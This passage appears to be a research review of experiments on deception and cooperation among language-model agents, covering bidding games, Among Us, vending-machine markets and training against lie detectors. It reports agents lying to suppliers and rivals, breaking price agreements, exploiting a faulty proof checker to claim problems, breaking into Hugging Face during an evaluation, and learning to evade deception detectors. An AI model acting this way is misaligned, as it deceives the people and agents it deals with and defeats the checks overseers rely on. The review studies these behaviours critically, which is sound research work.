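*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on inherited text, which studied generosity. Groups of 12 agents played the Donor Game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents created their own strategies by modifying those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

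Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change, and all five GPT-4o groups became less generous. Whether cooperation grew in the Claude groups depended on how generous the first generation was. In the three runs where it grew, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where it didn't.

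Selection may not have caused these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have shifted the strategies in those directions each time they rewrote them, regardless of which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared two markets in which groups of 20 agents answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged 1 unit per output token. When an agent went bankrupt, a newcomer replaced it, using a rewritten copy of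 a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

At first, agents got 37% of the answers right and used about 310 tokens per question. The average agent therefore lost just over 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market with fines but fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, where token use had almost halved. Prompts in that market included phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", and agents make more mistakes when they don't write out their working.

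In the comparison groups, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs this could be chance, but it suggests that Claude's rewriting tends to favour careful working even without selection. Selection therefore probably explains only part of the rise to 94%, though it does explain the fall to 10%, because that fall went against the tendency.

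Like wrong answers, misrepresentation could spread without bringing any reward itself. If a market favoured short sales pitches, and short pitches tended to leave out a product's faults, these omissions would become more common as pitches got shorter. Such pitches would mislead buyers, but they wouldn't count as deception in the functional sense, because selection would have favoured them for being short.

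### Newer models in related games

Later studies have tested newer models in related games. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In simulated populations of 12 agents, the more successful types then gradually replaced the others. When each type started with four agents, a fully cooperative population was the most common outcome for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative by this measure, although GPT-4o had been the least cooperative model in the Donor Game. The two games differ too much to show that OpenAI's models have changed, but the 2024 ranking from the Donor Game is a poor guide to current models.

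Zúñiga Bolívar also had the models criticise and rewrite their strategies. This raised the share of populations that became fully aggressive from 2% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 2% to only 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Rewriting can therefore make aggressive strategies more competitive, but it may also have made them less harmful. Claude's aggressive strategies had earned 1 point per round against each other, the payoff for mutual defection. After rewriting, they earned 2.4, closer to the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

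*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that large groups became mostly selfish in all three games tested when users copied whichever agents earned most. But in groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. This resembles the robot experiments, in which selecting whole colonies favoured useful signals.

Agents in the original Donor Game couldn't lie, because they sent no messages. The software reported their donations accurately, so they could look generous only by giving. Vallinder and Hughes suggested letting recipients write reviews of donors, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a donation game with public gossip. Once agents describe each other in words, a false report can damage a rival or protect an ally.

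### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of deception in adapting agents. In its Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent has a private profile with its true skills, costs and timetable. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, but neither bidder can honestly meet both conditions. One, a junior developer, would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other, a senior developer, could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

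GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only what the bidders write and chooses a winner. GPT-4o also plays an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's profile and counts the false claims. The client is told to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but it can't check those promises and remembers nothing from earlier contests. Based on the earlier bidder example, these conditions should produce the most lying.

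An agent adapts by rewriting its instructions after a session, once it has learned whether it won and read the client's feedback. The researchers gave this reflection one of three goals. In the neutral version, they asked the agent how it could have done better. In the honesty-guided version, they told it not to lie, because being caught would ruin its reputation. In the deception-guided version, they encouraged it to deceive and described ethics as "secondary to victory". In some experiments, the researchers also explicitly permitted the bidders to misrepresent themselves. In others, they only instructed the bidders to highlight their strengths and persuade the client.

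The table shows the results without that permission. A deceptive turn is one that contains at least one false claim.

| Model | Contests won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood, before → after | Deceptive turns, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
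| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

The share of deceptive turns rose for every model, and it also rose when the bidders had permission to deceive. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition causes deception to emerge spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

### Whether competition produced the deception

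Bidders were already lying in at least 84% of sessions before any agent had rewritten its instructions, so deception didn't emerge through adaptation. Adaptation could still make lying more frequent.

The figures for contests won are hard to interpret because the format may have changed between the "before" and "after" measurements. The "before" figures are identical to those from contests in which each bidder sent one proposal. In those contests, the two bidders' win rates add up to between 4% and 12%, although the client was instructed to name a winner. In the longer debates, they add up to 100%. The adaptation procedure uses five-turn sessions. If the "after" contests also always had a winner, GPT-5's 48% is slightly below the 50% expected against an equal opponent, and part of its apparent gain comes from the scoring.

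The debates offer a second baseline, though an imperfect one because the opponents differed. Gemini won 20% of its debates as first bidder against Grok and 78% against Qwen, so its 36% after adaptation could be an improvement or a decline. The evidence on lying is stronger. GPT-5 made false claims in 34% to 38% of its debate turns, compared with 78% after adaptation. But Grok, which debated only as second bidder, lied in 52% to 54% of its debate turns and in 48% after adaptation.

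Even the reported share of deceptive turns conflicts with another result. When each session contains only one proposal, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, but for GPT-5 they were 64% and 94%. Either the calculations did not follow the published definitions or the sessions did not match their description. Lying probably increased, since all six models showed a rise, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

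It's also unclear how much lying helped. DeepSeek had the largest increase in deceptive turns but the smallest increase in contests won. Ying and colleagues argue that restrained deception works better than frequent deception, partly because Kimi won 80% of debates against Qwen without permission to deceive and 66% with it. But Qwen received permission too, and its deceptive turns rose from 42% to 68%, so its better results could equally be evidence that lying more is an advantage.

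Ying and colleagues did not test the claim that deception is evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't do better and spread. Testing this would require a market full of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers and many generations. The researchers allowed each agent only one revision, to isolate its immediate effect. Their client also never learned to distrust promises, which it would have to do for honest bidders to benefit from widespread lying.

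The cause of the increase is also uncertain because the experiment lacked a control. Rewriting instructions can change behaviour regardless of who wins, as the random replacements in the arithmetic market suggest. Researchers could report randomly chosen wins and losses to some bidders. If those bidders lied just as much after reflecting, competition would not explain the increase. Another group could bid for a client that sees the private profiles, so that false promises have no value.

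### Honesty as a winning strategy

Ying and colleagues describe honest strategies as fragile, but agents with the honesty-guided goal often won, and Gemini won every contest in this condition. These results come from ten scenarios and three models. The bidders' instructions also still permitted deception, so the agents received conflicting advice.

Gemini made false claims in about 40% of its turns with the honesty-guided goal, compared with 82% with the neutral one. But Gemini and Kimi both made more false claims per session with the honesty-guided goal, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7. The researchers interpret this increase as greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of false claims. For Gemini, the number of false claims per deceptive turn roughly tripled, which the share of deceptive turns doesn't show.

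The researchers let agents adapt in one scenario, then tested them in nine others to see whether the strategies carried over. Agents that hadn't adapted won between 11% and 22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every contest with the deception-guided goal, while Qwen won 67% with the honesty-guided goal. Qwen's two results differ by only three of the nine scenarios, although the researchers repeated each run three times. Honest advice transferred less well but still brought a large improvement. The client in the new scenarios still couldn't verify anything, which favours promising whatever the client wants. A client that sometimes checked would be a better test of whether deception works in different environments.

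In their reflections under the neutral goal, Gemini chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Chen and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acts. The rewritten instructions provide unusual evidence about intent, however, because they become part of the next prompt. Researchers could delete a sentence that recommends false promises and see whether the agent stops making them.

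Under the deception-guided goal, Gemini acknowledged only 67% of the deception that the auditor found, and Qwen 70%. Under the other goals, agents acknowledged all of it. Ying and colleagues call this underreporting self-deception, but the agents may have learned a different name for deception from their instructions. Kimi, for example, described misleading information about its alternatives as "bluffing".

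Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96% of the time. They also agreed closely with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. But the auditor looked only for statements that contradicted a bidder's profile. These measures would not detect a bidder that learned to praise the client's taste, so the study provides no evidence about flattery.

### Threats and promises in a fight over resources

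*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied false statements about the future, whereas a lie in the Bidding Arena is a false statement about a fixed profile. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini controlled industry and military forces and could attack their neighbours to seize industry. Military forces and polluting industry used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The agents' prompt included the false claim that they could restore the biosphere.

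In some versions, each agent announced whether it would attack in the next turn and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did. When agents had no explicit permission to lie, 44% of announcements didn't match the agent's next action, compared with 65% when they had permission. Most mismatches were bluffs, where an agent threatened to attack and then didn't, or diversions, where it attacked someone other than the target it had named. Permission doubled the share of diversions from 17% to 34%. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most 2% of announcements.

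These figures probably overstate deception, because a mismatch can also be a change of plan. For example, an agent with five military units might threaten a neighbour with three, which then builds three more. The attack would now fail, so the agent might sensibly call it off even if the threat was sincere. Permission to lie can't change the military situation in the game, so the increase to 65% is better evidence of deliberate misdirection. To measure how often agents deceive without that permission, researchers could privately ask each agent what it plans to do as it makes each announcement.

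With announcements, the biosphere collapsed in 7% of games instead of 40%, but the proportion of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly. Information about neighbours' resources almost tripled the number of attacks, while the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%. Permission to lie was also associated with a better-preserved biosphere and more survivors, so in this game more false announcements didn't mean a worse outcome for the group.

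Some agents could also see how reliable their neighbours' earlier announcements had been. This barely changed the overall rate of mismatches, though broken promises of peace became rarer. Unlike the bidder in the earlier example, no agent revised its strategy in response to what it had gained or lost by lying. Bhandary and colleagues note that the prompts never update and that the behaviour comes from prompting, not learning. The results show how GPT-5 mini behaves in this game, but they can't show that the game made it more deceptive.

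The study is inconsistent about the effect of telling agents how much of the biosphere remained. According to its abstract, this information reduced depletion. In the detailed results, which are the better guide, agents with the information preserved less of a large biosphere (57%, compared with 73% without it), and their rate of mismatches stayed about the same.

### Vague answers in Among Us

Agents can also mislead by being vague. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight agents, all using Llama 3.2, a 2024 model family. Each agent kept a short memory of recent events during a game. Google's Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, which means vague or noncommittal language, such as claiming to have been near a room without seeing what happened.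 It classified 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealing relevant facts. The rest were incomplete or impossible to classify.

None of these types predicted which side won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games also tend to have more meetings, which give agents more chances to be vague. The share of vague statements in each meeting would show whether agents became more evasive under pressure.

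It's also uncertain how much of the vagueness was deceptive. Equivocation was the most common category for crewmates too, although they had no secret role to protect, so Llama may just hedge a lot in either role. Gemini's labels matched human ones for 86% of 50 sampled statements, but the two human coders agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so even people found these categories hard to apply.

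Sarkar and colleagues' impostors accused other players more often after weight updates. The Llama impostors weren't retrained and started every game with no record of earlier ones. An impostor that lost after a vague answer couldn't learn from the loss, so equivocation could remain common across 1,100 games even though it didn't help anyone win. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and rules were different.

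## Observations of large groups of agents

Researchers have also watched current language models work or trade together for long periods, in groups of up to 100. These agents have email, money, shared files and a long history with each other, so unplanned behaviour has more chances to appear than in a short game. But the models are already trained, their weights stay fixed, and no one compares them with a copy that skipped the relevant part of the training. Observation alone therefore can't satisfy the three checks described at the start.

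When one of these agents misleads another, it may be imitating human text or following its instructions. It may also have learned the behaviour from rewards on tasks it did alone, or from training alongside other agents. These explanations can all be partly true of the same model.

### A hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had its own mathematician persona and wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the automatic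 checker accepted. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but only the checker enforced this.

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a group of agents that solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour, before one of them found a weakness that made the checker accept a trivial proof in place of a real one. The method spread over about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the other 34 problems. An accepted proof locked the problem for everyone else, so an agent that kept working honestly could lose it to a fake. Some agents switched to cheating after they saw the checker accept fakes.

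About 9% of the agents became cheats, and another 5% started honestly but later joined them. A further 24% reported the problem, and 62% never noticed it. Of the 38 or so agents that knew about the method, 24 reported it and 14 used it.

Agents that cheated the checker with fake proofs did not deceive their peers in the functional sense, because they got credit from the checker whatever other agents believed. A fake in the library could mislead a reader who assumed that the checker accepted only real proofs, and some of the 62 agents that noticed nothing may have believed this, but their false belief brought the cheats no credit. Agents that passed the method on in private messages gave the recipients an accurate idea of how it worked. An agent that assured a suspicious colleague that its proof was sound, in order to keep the credit, would have deceived a peer in the functional sense, but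 Kumari describes no such case.

The library helped the fake proofs spread because it kept exactly the proofs that the checker accepted. As with the rewritten prompts in the arithmetic market, selection acted on text while the weights stayed the same.

The agents that reported the cheating may have had mixed motives. One discovered it after losing a difficult problem, and some argued that cheaters should lose their credit and the problems should reopen, which would have given honest agents another chance. Self-interest doesn't explain other agents' behavior as well. One agent tested the weakness, warned everybody on the public board, filed a report and left the simulation. Researchers could separate these motives by checking whether agents also report fake solutions to problems they never wanted to solve.

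The reports had no effect during the run. Agents couldn't remove a fake, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat, and nobody monitored the reports as they came in. If a developer had then copied the agents with the most credit, cheating would probably have become more common, even though more agents had reported cheating than had cheated. The agents that stopped work in protest would have had little chance of being copied.

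All 100 agents ran on the same model under the same rule against cheating, so differences in training can't explain why some cheated and others objected. The difference must come from their personas, what each agent saw, and chance. Training may explain why the model was capable of both. Rewards from automatic checkers on single-agent tasks could have taught it to satisfy the checker and ignore the purpose of the task. The objections could reflect the instruction not to cheat, or training on the many human accounts of research misconduct. Multi-agent training might also have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the behaviour. The role of competition remains unconfirmed without a comparison run in which an accepted proof doesn't lock the problem.

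### Emails between competing vendors

Vending-Bench Arena shows in more detail what competing agents tell each other. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built this simulated market, where each agent operates a vending machine at the same location for a year. Each agent starts with $500, buys from simulated suppliers, and can email its rivals or trade with them. Its score is its own profit.

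Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 of these simulated years, which involved 13 models. An AI judge classified each email, and a program checked the factual claims against the simulator's records. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false factual claims, manipulation, threats or collusion. About a fifth of these involved collusion, though agents that fix prices may be honest with each other while harming customers. About two-thirds, or 8.2% of all emails, contained false factual claims.

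Few of the false claims could be shown to be deliberate. The main judge examined the written reasoning behind 131 of these emails and found clear intent to mislead in none. Two other judges found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. They saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the true numbers may be higher. The main judge also found 69 emails that had looked acceptable until the reasoning showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something.

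Most false claims were about past payments or deliveries. The agents that made the 137 false claims about payments could all have checked their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had read those records within the previous simulated day. They may have lied, or they may have misread or forgotten what they saw.

Agents with little stock sent more misaligned emails, with odds 1.58 times as high. When Li and colleagues separated the types of misaligned email in an exploratory analysis, low stock made no clear difference to false claims (1.07 times the odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.63). The increase came mainly from manipulation, such as creating artificial urgency or presenting unfair terms as generous. The odds of manipulation were more than eight times as high, although the interval runs from 2.6 to 39. If false claims were a tactic, we would expect more of them when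 an agent needed something from its rivals, so confusion is a good explanation for many of them. The manipulation looks more strategic, and unfair terms presented as generous resemble the false "compromises" in *Deal or No Deal?*.

An agent was also more likely to send a rival a misaligned email if one of the rival's last five emails to it was misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a rate of 10% to between 15% and 16%. The link was weaker, at 1.42 times the odds, when the researchers compared each agent only with itself. The agents may have been retaliating or imitating, but the link could also arise when two agents argue about the same missing delivery and both get the facts wrong.

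Misaligned emails became less common over the year. The odds fell by about 10% every 30 days, which would leave them at roughly a quarter of their initial level by the end. If an agent was learning from experience that misleading others helped it, it should have done so more often, unless its rivals were also learning to distrust it. Bankruptcy removed some agents from the market, but this can't fully explain the decline, because individual agents also became less likely to send such emails.

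These figures leave out most broken promises. The researchers could check 467 promises of money or goods in emails they had classed as neutral, and agents kept 31.5% of them. They broke about 320, almost as many as the 325 misaligned emails. Some agents probably changed their plans, as with some of the cancelled threats in the game with GPT-5 mini, but others may never have intended to keep their promises.

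### Invented quotes and broken truces

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) contains clearer cases of lying. The paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and had failed to negotiate a lower price. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

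Opus was the only vendor in that run, so competition with other agents can't explain the lie. It still deceived a counterparty for profit, in a market where, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulated suppliers can also be adversarial.

Agents also misled their rivals. Inc. Russia describes a round from the summer of 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The drinks cost $1.50 each, so Sol gave up only one cent of a 65-cent margin. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. Opus later broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also planned to undercut some minimum prices while still negotiating them, which is stronger evidence of intent than a broken promise alone. In an earlier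 round, according to Futurism, Claude directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

Behaviour varied greatly between models in the same kind of market. Li and colleagues found rates of misaligned emails from 3.5% to 38.1%, though these are rough because some models sent very few emails. The rates differed more between versions from one company than between companies, and were unrelated to how well a model ran a business alone. Andon Labs has seen similar changes between versions. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model largely avoided the deception of its predecessors, but its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later Claude model that lied to a supplier about a competing quote. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but lied to suppliers.

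High profits did not require lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and had the highest average balance in the solo version, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers, averaged $14,428.

The differences between versions suggest that much of the behaviour depends on how companies trained the models, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible. Models could have learned to invent quotes and break price agreements from the many examples in human writing. Rewards for completing business tasks on their own could have made such tactics more common, which would fit the lie Opus told when it had no rivals. Training against other negotiators could have had the same effect. To distinguish these explanations, a company would have to run the same market with versions of a model saved before and after each stage of training.

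Instructions are hard to rule out as a cause of the agents' deception. Li and colleagues searched the agents' prompts for terms related to deception or collusion and found none in the 52 they could read. But in an earlier solo test, the prompt reportedly told the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. If the Arena's prompts used similar wording, a model could have read it as permission to lie, and the search would have missed it. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs also acknowledges that the models knew they were in a simulation and that its examples are closer to anecdotes than to a reliable comparison of models.

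*Toolflation* (2026) avoids some of these problems. Its seller agents work under a neutral instruction and repeatedly rewrite the descriptions of real software tools, and buyer agents choose a tool from the description alone. Because the tools' actual outputs are on record, the researchers can measure how much worse off a misleading description leaves the buyer.

### A start-up's simulated society

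The evidence from Emergence World 2 is much weaker. In September 2026, Emergence, a start-up that sells AI tools to small businesses, released results from a 16-day simulation with seven identical environments, each populated by different models. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports the company's claims that agents lied, stole, tried to hide what they were doing and voted to "kill" another agent after accepting false information without checking it.

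These descriptions come from the company's demonstration of its own product and give no rates showing how common the lies were. The researchers also introduced phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns, so some of the agents' deception may have been a reaction to these. The rest could have come from stories about societies under threat, and the agents' instructions or earlier rewards may have contributed. Emergence says that agents adapted as they interacted, but this doesn't show that deception brought them any advantage. Researchers could usefully run the same environments without the attacks and compare the number of false statements.

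### Giving up a score to help other agents

Some agents have helped others at their own expense, although rewarding individual success would not obviously encourage this. In July 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through message boards they had set up. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, described agents that sacrificed their own evaluation scores to gain information for the others.

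One conjecture from the online discussion of these findings is that cooperative multi-agent training produced this behaviour. Suppose five agents train together, and each receives the sum of everyone's scores:

$$R_i=\sum_{j=1}^{5}s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if agent $j$ solves its task and 0 if it doesn't. One agent has a 90% chance of success. If it helps the other four, its own chance falls to 10%, but each of theirs rises from 20% to 50%. The helper loses 0.8 points on average and the others gain 1.2 between them. Training would discourage this help if each agent received only its own score, but a shared reward raises the helper's expected reward by 0.4, so helping becomes more common. The robots' colony selection favoured useful signals for the same reason. An agent that learned this habit in training might keep it in an evaluation where scores are separate.

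OpenAI has confirmed that it trains systems of agents that communicate while working on the same task. It also believes multi-agent training led some agents without communication tools to find other ways to collaborate. Supporters of the conjecture point out that some agents kept helping after they had finished their own tasks, and that OpenAI used team rewards years earlier to train agents to play the video game Dota 2. They also contrast the incident with Anthropic's experiments, in which groups of agents cooperated less smoothly. However, those experiments used different models and tasks.

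It is not publicly known how OpenAI divided rewards among the agents, or whether each agent had its own score during training. These details matter because an agent that never had its own score can't have learned to give it up.

Agents may instead make sacrifices because they learned to follow instructions, even without a shared score. Some training methods reward a helper agent when the agent coordinating it succeeds. The helper can then do well by following whatever instructions it finds, and it might later treat an assignment on a message board as an order. If this is right, sacrifices should depend on whether another agent asked for them, whereas if shared reward is responsible, they should depend on how much the agent expects the group to gain. The incident seems to include examples of both. Many sacrifices followed requests from agents that were recruiting others, but some agents volunteered,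 and at least one weighed the benefit to the group against its own risk.

The agents may also be imitating human writing, since people often write admiringly about those who make sacrifices for a team. An experiment could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same communication channels, rewarding one for the group's total score and the other for its own. It could then test both in groups where scores are separate. It should also record whether the agents are honest with outsiders, which the robot experiments didn't test.

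## Experiments that change the incentive to mislead

If agents mislead each other because they are rewarded for it, changing the reward should change how often they do it. Some experiments change one part of the environment, such as the reward or the evidence a receiver gets, and measure the effect. They provide better evidence about causes than observations of large groups. But if measured deception falls, the agents may have become more honest, or they may have learned to mislead in ways the researchers' measure misses.

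### Penalising false beliefs

The most direct change is to make the listener's beliefs part of the speaker's reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Five facts describe the house, such as whether it is big or has a garage. Nothing in the buyer's prompt suggests that the seller might lie. After each message, a language model estimates what the buyer believes.

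Let $\phi$ list the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ messages. The researchers define belief misalignment as

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\right)$$

where the bars mean the total difference across the five facts. Suppose the house is small and the buyer is 50% sure that it is big. If the seller calls it spacious and the buyer becomes 90% sure, $M$ is 0.4. If the seller admits that it is small and the buyer's belief falls to 10%, $M$ is −0.4. Saying nothing gives 0. The measure therefore counts a true statement that creates a false impression, and it doesn't favour silence over honesty.

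Abdulhai and colleagues also measured belief misalignment in conversations about nutrition, charitable donations and dividing items. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task. The table gives some of the results, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

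| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained only for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline reduction of 77.6% compares the last model with the instruction-tuned one. The reduction is 74% compared with the model the researchers started from. Task reward fell by almost a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the drop as not significant. Honesty may not have caused the loss, because the model trained only for task reward lost just as much, and fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced misalignment without lowering task reward. Instructions were less reliable than training. A larger Llama model scored 0.75 when told to be truthful,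 compared with 0.67 without the instruction.

It is less clear whether the trained seller became honest. One reason to think it did is that a measure based on beliefs is hard to satisfy with half-truths. But the same measure supplied both the reward and the test result, and it covers only five facts. A seller could invent a rival buyer or praise the buyer's taste without changing the buyer's beliefs about those facts. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity. Human ratings of the trained seller's conversations would help settle the question.

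### Whether detection selects for subtler deception

A common objection to penalising deception is that training can only penalise the deception someone detects, so it will favour deception that escapes detection. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this on single language models in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their detector reads a model's internal activity and flags likely lies. The training scheme assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie.

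If the detector caught lies at random with probability $p$, a lie would be worth

$$2(1-p)-p=2-3p$$

on average. This exceeds 1 only when $p$ is below 1/3, so by the reasoning in the bidder example, catching half of all lies should be enough. It wasn't. When models learned from their own attempts and the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, they went on to lie in more than 85% of their answers. A detector's misses aren't random, so a model that tries many answers can learn which kinds of lie get through. The thresholds from game theory assume that a liar can't do this.

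The same study also provides evidence against the objection. Training with detectors that caught over 90% of lies generally produced honest models. With a detector that caught 95%, one model lied in 8% of its answers. Undetected lies were probably too rare for training to reinforce them. A strong penalty for departing from an honest earlier version of the model also helped keep models honest. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers rather than their own attempts lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

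The detector scored many of the evasive models' answers as more suspicious than honest answers, but still below the threshold for flagging them. A stricter threshold would have caught these answers but also raised more false alarms.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports a similar split in a more realistic coding task, where models can cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Some models trained against a deception detector stayed honest, while others learned to hide their deception. The risk of hidden deception may be higher in multi-agent reinforcement learning, because agents normally learn from their own attempts. But if a co-player keeps learning, as the critic did alongside the solver in debate training, a trick that works on it now may fail later.

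### Giving the receiver evidence

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knew what each cell on a map was worth, and another had to choose cells using only the first agent's reports. In some runs, the first agent exaggerated the value of poor cells, so the second chose those and left the valuable ones for the first. The paper attributes this to the second agent being unable to check the reports and to rewards for both joint and individual success. Letting the second agent look up some values, with the rewards unchanged, would test whether being unable to check the reports contributed to the deception.

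*PROVE* (2026) describes a game in which agents can provide evidence. Two language-model agents each solve a task with software tools, exchange messages for five rounds and then accept or reject each other's work. Over repeated games, they might learn to approve each other's work without checking it. Giving approval in the hope of receiving it is a form of flattery, so this is one of the few training experiments relevant to flattery between agents.

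A program calculates the reward from fixed rules. An agent has the evidence it needs only if it received its partner's complete tool log, so the program cuts the log into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the partner's messages. In one version of the game, each message can contain only 200 characters. Five messages hold about 1,000 characters, but the logs typically have 3,000 to 17,000, so agents should always reject. In the other version, agents can send the whole log and should accept correct work once they have verified it.

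No language model judges the result, so agents have no judge to persuade or flatter. But fixed rules also have gaps. A log of 10,000 characters has 200 pieces, and two of them could differ from the original without failing the check. Changing a single piece could be enough to make a failed test in the log look like a passed one. A log of 3,000 characters has only 60 pieces, so all of them would have to match. The rule also shows only that the log arrived, so an agent could learn to request logs and approve the work without reading them. Planting errors in some logs would show whether agents check what they receive.

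A developer can instead constrain the sender during training. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a stricter form of the obedience constraint, in which following the sender's signal has to benefit the receiver by at least a margin $\epsilon$. For the bidders' agency, this would mean

$$0.3-0.7q\ge\epsilon$$

With no margin, the agency can lie for 3/7 of unskilled bidders. A margin of 0.1 reduces this to 2/7, and a margin of 0.3 rules out lying. In the paper's experiments, larger margins and heavier penalties for violating them made the sender more honest, meaning that its signals differed more between situations.

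A sender can't evade this constraint by rewording a lie, because the constraint depends on how the receiver fares. However, the developer has to know the true situation and the receiver's payoffs during training, which is easy in a small game but much harder when agents negotiate over something whose value is uncertain.

### Reputation among learning agents

A reputation system makes future help depend on past conduct, without anyone inspecting messages. An agent may therefore give up some reward now to be treated well later. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can learn to use such a system. Ten agents met in random pairs, and each could give up 1 unit of reward to give its partner 5. Every agent had a public label, good or bad, which a social norm updated after each encounter.

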